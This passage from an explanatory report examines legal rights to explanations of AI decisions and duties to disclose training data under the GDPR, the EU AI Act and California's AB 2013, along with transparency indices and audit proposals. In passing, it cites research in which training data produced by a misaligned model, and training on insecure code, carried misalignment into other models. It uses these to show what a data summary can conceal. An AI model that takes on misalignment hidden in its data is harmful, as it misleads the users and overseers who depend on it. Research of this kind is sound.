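The ruling concerns how a company used *her* data, and the Court did not discuss training data. The Vienna court had asked whether she should also learn where the parameters came from, which might have led to the records behind the score, but the Court did not address that question separately. A rejected applicant could still argue that she can't understand the procedure without knowing whose records the model was trained on. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) offers some support, arguing that the right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how a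 decision was made, not just the output of current XAI methods. But the kind of explanation the Court suggested requires no training data.

The right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It may also change, because in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft law to amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

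### An uncertain right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, such as when an employer rejects an applicant after reading a score from a hiring system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by such decisions can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, education and access to essential services. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

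It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, but it did delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

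The Act also generally won't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this rule could leave people without a right under Article 86 for most systems in use today, perhaps for many years. The GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a request in December 2026, at least when no human took part in the decision.

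### Duties to publish a summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used for training, following an official template. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement started only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

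California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses at least twelve topics.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop California from enforcing the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, reports Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so developers still have to comply.

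These duties do little for people who can demand an explanation of a decision. A bank's use of a loan model can give applicants a right to an explanation under the GDPR, but the model is normally neither general-purpose nor generative, so the bank need not publish a summary of its training data. The AI Act will require documentation of the data behind high-risk systems, but that requirement has been postponed to December 2027. A chatbot's developer has to publish a summary, but most chatbot answers are not decisions that give anyone a right to an explanation.

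### What a summary can explain

Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from one of her drawings. A summary of the training data might tell her where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, so she could check whether her drawing was there at the time. But the California law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may learn only that the developer could have used it.

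The same limit applies to people who want to explain what a system does. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the required details include the sources of the data, the collection dates, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. These facts would answer some questions better than others:

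| The summary states | This could help explain | But not |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Why a chatbot often repeats opinions from one website | Which posts led to a particular answer |
| When the developer collected them | Why it does not know about a recent event | Why it is wrong about an older one |
| That they include copyrighted material | How it can imitate a living artist | Whether it learned from a particular drawing |
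| That they include personal information | How it can know about a private person | Where it learned a particular fact about her |

Even the answers in the middle column are guesses until someone tests the model. An accurate summary can also omit the most important fact. For example, "number sequences written by a language model" would correctly describe some of Cloud and colleagues' data without revealing that that language model was misaligned.

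When the full training data are public, as with the Allen Institute's OLMo models, people can use OLMoTrace to find training text that matches a model's output. They can also count how often a false claim appears, or remove some passages and train a small model without them. If an output explanation highlights a suspicious word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup experiment, they can look for it in the training data, which outsiders can't do when the data are secret.

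Publishing a model's training data seems compatible with good performance. OLMo 2, whose training data is public, had the highest average score in Steerling-8B's benchmark comparison, though all the models compared were small by 2026 standards. But public data can still be hard to learn from, because few people can afford to retrain even a model of that size.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 developers of large, widely used models on how open they are. Its 100 indicators cover training data, computing power, monitoring and other subjects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and computing power.

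The researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones, so the 18-point fall does not prove that companies became that much more secretive. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to gather information about six companies themselves, and may have missed some of what those companies had published. But some of the fall was real. For example, Meta released no technical report for its main Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

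IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' parameters but scored only 32 and 26. Researchers can therefore study in detail how these models work internally while knowing little about their training data.

On the part of the index about how companies build their models, those that sell mainly to other businesses received around five times as many points on average as the rest. One possible reason is that business customers can refuse to buy a product until they get answers.

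The index came out in December 2025, before California's law took effect and the EU began to enforce its own, so it can't show whether either law has made developers more open.

### Reasons for secrecy

xAI argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). There is something to this. A small, well-chosen dataset can match a much larger one, as Kutasov and colleagues found, so a competitor who obtained it could save a lot of work. But Anthropic published that finding, which suggests that a company can share lessons about its data without giving away all of it.

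The argument that disclosure would help competitors copy a model is weaker against a high-level summary of the training data. A list of sources and dates reveals far less than the examples themselves, or the proportions and order in which a developer used them. But a model's behaviour can depend on those details, so disclosures that are more useful for explaining a model are also likely to be more useful to competitors.

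Supporters of the California law question whether the data are xAI's secret. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the AI policy group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming trade secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it took from other people. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws let people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. That is plausible for someone choosing between chatbots, but existing user experiments do not show that descriptions of training data lead people to trust the right systems.

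Copyright gives developers another reason to say little about their training data, because a summary that names a website may help illustrators and writers sue. That is hardly a reason for lawmakers to excuse them from disclosure, since people whose work a company used unlawfully have a legitimate interest in finding out.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to release all the training data. Medical records and bank files contain facts about people who never agreed to have them published. Even checking an explanation can require other people's data. The Austrian expert, for example, requested a list of scores. Privacy is a weak objection to releasing a summary, though, because a bank can report how many borrowers its records cover without identifying any of them.

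### Access without publication

The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person who complained may see. A judge might examine other people's scores and confirm that the company applied the same method to everyone, without showing that person the scores. The Court also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

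Regulators can also send in auditors. The European Parliament and Council gave the EU's AI Office the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep any data and documents the office needs. The office can appoint outside experts and fine companies that supply false or incomplete information. These powers apply to the systems it supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. An auditor who could see the training data could check claims that users have to take on trust. But auditors look for violations of the AI Act, and might never explain to a user why a chatbot gave her a strange answer.

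Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, propose that companies disclose the mix of data they use instead of the data themselves. A regulator would decide which categories of data are allowed, set limits on the share of each, and cap the total risk to things like privacy and fairness. The company would then choose the shares *w* that give the best performance:

maximise performance(*w*), subject to risk(*w*) ≤ cap

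Suppose a phone company is building a model to assess its customers' credit. Trained only on billing records, the model is right 70% of the time and has a risk score of 10. If location histories make up 20% of the training data, accuracy rises to 76% and the risk score to 20. If they make up half, accuracy rises to 78% and the risk score to 40. With the risk score capped at 25, the company would choose the 20% mix and could describe that mix to customers in a short report.

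Yalta and Yalta want institutions to justify decisions by pointing to this approved mix rather than to the model's internal workings. That comes closer than most proposals to explaining the data *instead* of the model. They write that people affected by automated decisions rarely ask how a model works, and want to know which data it used and who oversees the decisions. But the woman in the Austrian case wanted to know how the company had arrived at her own score. The mix, like any data-centric explanation, would be the same for every customer. The shares in the mix can also mislead people, as they would have for the model that Wang and colleagues trained mostly on insecure code and then corrected with a few secure examples.

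A developer could also keep its data private and answer questions about them. It could run a search tool like OLMoTrace on its own datasets, or calculate influence scores, and release only the results. The illustrator could then ask about her drawing without seeing anyone else's work. The developer would have to limit what people can ask, since enough answers could reveal private or valuable parts of the data.

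People would still need a reason to believe the answers. An auditor could test a search service with works she knows the developer has, such as those licensed from a publisher, and with works written after training ended. If the service found all of the first group and none of the second, people would have some reason to trust it. Influence scores would be harder to check, because someone would have to remove the examples and retrain the model, and normally only the developer could do that for a large private model.
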